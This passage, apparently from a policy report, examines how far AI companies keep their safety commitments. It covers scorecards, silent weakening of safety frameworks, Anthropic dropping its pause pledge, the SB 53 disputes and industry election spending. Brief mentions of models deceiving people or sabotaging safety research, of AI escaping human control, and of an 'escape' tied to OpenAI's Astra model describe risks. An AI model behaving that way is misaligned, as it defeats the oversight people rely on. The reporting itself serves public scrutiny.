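A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, though the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep secret how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too high, since companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Even a deserved high score does not show that the promise changed anything, because OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway.

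For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, judging how good their safety work was as well as whether it existed. The experts used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems.

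The institute campaigns for a pause, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement against superintelligence. The experts, who included Stuart Russell, chose their own weightings. So the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before METR started work inside Anthropic and before OpenAI's pauses.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checked whether someone reading the company's own account of a revision would learn of each important change. In 64% of cases, the reader would not learn of the change, or would learn only that something of that general kind had changed.

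Of the existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that made a commitment stronger. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments that companies added to their frameworks. Claude models did much of the sorting, and only Zhu checked it by hand, which is a concern because the study covers Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

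| Company | White House commitments with public evidence | Safety Index grade | Framework changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 57% |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 62% |
| Google | 77% | C | 63% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 67% |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | Published no account of its changes |

Anthropic's figure in the last column excludes five revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. No other company published such copies.

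Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies to justify important changes to their frameworks. Companies did not clearly announce 60% of such changes before that date and 67% after it. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so it does not prove that the law had no effect. A company can comply with the law by explaining why it made a revision without listing what changed.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

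Anthropic (2026) made the most prominent change on 24 February 2026, when it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it drops the company's duty to pause unilaterally. It replaces that duty with regular risk reports, some outside review, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals against which the company grades itself.

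Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation. Another reason was that Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

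The first reason is serious, but it was just as true in 2023. Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, and the policy already had an exception for emergencies caused by a reckless rival. By 2026, however, the models had come close enough to the thresholds for the promise to constrain the company, and a promise to stop is useful only if it is still in force at that point.

Anthropic explained its loosened pause commitment openly and at length, but it was less open about the rest of the revision. Zhu counted 86 important changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment and only 4 strengthened one. Anthropic did not mention 27 of the 86 in its account, including the end of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

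Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise in much the same way. In 2023 it promised to define warning-sign tests for its fourth safety level before releasing a model under the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without having defined those tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

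One reviewer for the Safety Index thought the February revision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic wasn't the first to retreat. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and the reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the companies were retreating before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

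### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

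The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories to the petition, and the organisers had more than 1,000 names within a week. Signatories included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. Some had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models.

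The charge about racing is the best documented because it rests on Anthropic's own share prospectus. The company told investors that a "virtuous cycle", in which each Claude model helps to build the next, could give it a competitive advantage, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Amodei describes the same process as a reason to slow down. He could believe both, but the company cited the advantage to attract investors.

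The charge about lobbying is weaker. The organisers alleged that Anthropic had tried to dilute bills in California and New York. Anthropic did win changes to SB 1047 and had doubts about the RAISE Act, but it also supported SB 53 while OpenAI and Meta were lobbying against that bill.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, it had defended itself by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that a spokesperson also said it had been the first laboratory to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The Safety Index supports the comparison with other companies, since Anthropic ranked first, but its grade was only a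 C+. The ranking does not answer the signatories, who had not claimed that Anthropic's rivals were safer.

### What OpenAI asked for and what it opposed

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for licences, tests before release and independent audits. SB 1047 included the tests and audits but not licences, and OpenAI opposed it. SB 53 included none of the three, and OpenAI lobbied against it as well.

OpenAI's usual defence is that it wanted these rules from Congress rather than the states. This explains its position on SB 1047 fairly well, but not why Altman also spoke in 2025 against requiring federal approval before models are released.

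The company also argued in its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom that large firms can afford to comply but "early-stage teams often cannot", as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled a year later. This is a poor objection to SB 53, which exempts small companies from most of its duties, though it is a fair one to many other regulations.

By August 2026 OpenAI wanted California to make the law stricter. Its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and the company had paused some internal work on it until it had better security. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that imposed the same burdens on its competitors would then have helped it commercially. It would also have made another escape less likely, so it is impossible to tell from the request alone which motive mattered more.

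OpenAI also faced an early test of whether SB 53 can hold a company to its own framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxy measures.

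Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode campaigns for AI regulation, saw no ambiguity in the same documents. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation. Whoever was right, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. If a company can interpret unclear wording in its own favour when it launches a model, the duty to follow its framework does not constrain it much.

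The law does not directly require anyone outside the company to check its reports, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that others can use against them. The Midas Project's complaint gives this some support, since the group could make it only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's rating.

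### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google had published one just before Seoul, and Meta published its own a week before Paris. xAI published only a draft, on the day the Paris summit opened. It said a revised version would follow within three months, but took six to publish it.

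xAI then broke the finished policy almost at once. It released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, who credits the discovery to the watchdog AI Lab Watch. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of the other company leaders and supported SB 1047, so the gap between word and act is probably widest at his company.

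Google met the Seoul deadline but was late in publishing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opened the model to the public in March 2025 and published the information about three weeks later. Google justified the delay by saying the first release was experimental, although people were already using the model.

Google DeepMind has also made one of its thresholds harder to check. Its framework once gave a doubling of the speed of AI progress as an example of acceleration that would require stronger protections. The company dropped the number from a later version, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Hassabis has said he would support a pause, but the reviewers for the Safety Index found that his company had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its framework.

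Meta's 2026 framework added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11, the best balance of any large revision in Zhu's study. But the reviewers thought Meta had retreated on pausing, which may matter more than many smaller additions. They also criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it, since outsiders depend on employees to learn whether a company follows its framework.

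### Money in elections

Companies and their executives can also act on their views by funding political campaigns. Much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, began in 2025 and wants a single national framework and lighter regulation. The Next Web (2026) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI is another major donor. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the network had grown to $140 million by August 2026.

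Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation, reportedly on condition that it spend the money on public education and not on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC Public First, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that super PACs affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June. Meta funds its own super PACs in Texas and California.

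Groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic spent more than $15 million for and against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress, according to WYSU (2026). One advertisement attacked laws like his as a "chaotic patchwork". Bores lost in June. Nathan Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash against them brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

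In the same month, OpenAI published a blueprint that built on the RAISE Act. Brockman was funding a campaign against Bores, the law's sponsor, while his company recommended parts of the law to Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, and a person can oppose a state law but support a federal version of it. But voters had little way of knowing that the people behind the attacks accepted so much of what Bores had done.

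Voters also often could not tell that AI was the issue behind the industry's advertisements. Researchers who had collected more than 175 of these by August found that most did not discuss AI. This fits badly with the leaders' wish for democratic decisions about AI. The same objection applies to any group on either side that campaigns this way.

### Interest, competition or changed evidence

When new evidence changes people's minds, they can usually cite it, and their policy changes in the direction it supports. OpenAI's August request to California fits this pattern, since the monitoring it asked for might have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's February revision mostly doesn't, because the company had not found that its models were less dangerous than it once feared, and Amodei soon warned of the opposite. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply, which justified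 rewriting them but not dropping the duty to pause.

Competition explains that revision better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that one company's commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. If this was the reason, Anthropic should support rules that bind everybody, as it mostly has, and should restore its own commitments when rivals match them. If OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait and Anthropic still refused to lengthen it, competition would look more like an excuse.

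Competition is a poor explanation when a company opposes a rule that would bind its main rivals equally, as OpenAI did with SB 53. OpenAI's interest in lower costs and fewer obligations explains its opposition better. The law would not bind Chinese developers, but publishing a safety framework takes too little work to make any company lose its lead. Self-interest would also explain why companies more readily announce that they have strengthened a promise than that they have weakened one. Zhu does not infer a motive, since the staff who write the announcements may simply be proudest of what is new.

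Planned share sales gave OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to manage what they said. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, who said in June that their talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause and $380 billion when it withdrew the promise, but does not claim that one caused the other. Anthropic's value rose throughout that period, so almost any change of policy would have coincided with a higher value.

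A company's conduct after it has sold its shares is better evidence. Anthropic announced its waiting period and the details of its training delay eleven days after its listing, when it no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering. This counts somewhat against Marcus's explanation, although the founders still own shares and the prospectus had already mentioned a delay. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. According to Fortune (2026), it began training a model much more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Two weeks later, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. If OpenAI stops asking for limits after its own sale, Marcus's explanation will have proved correct for OpenAI.
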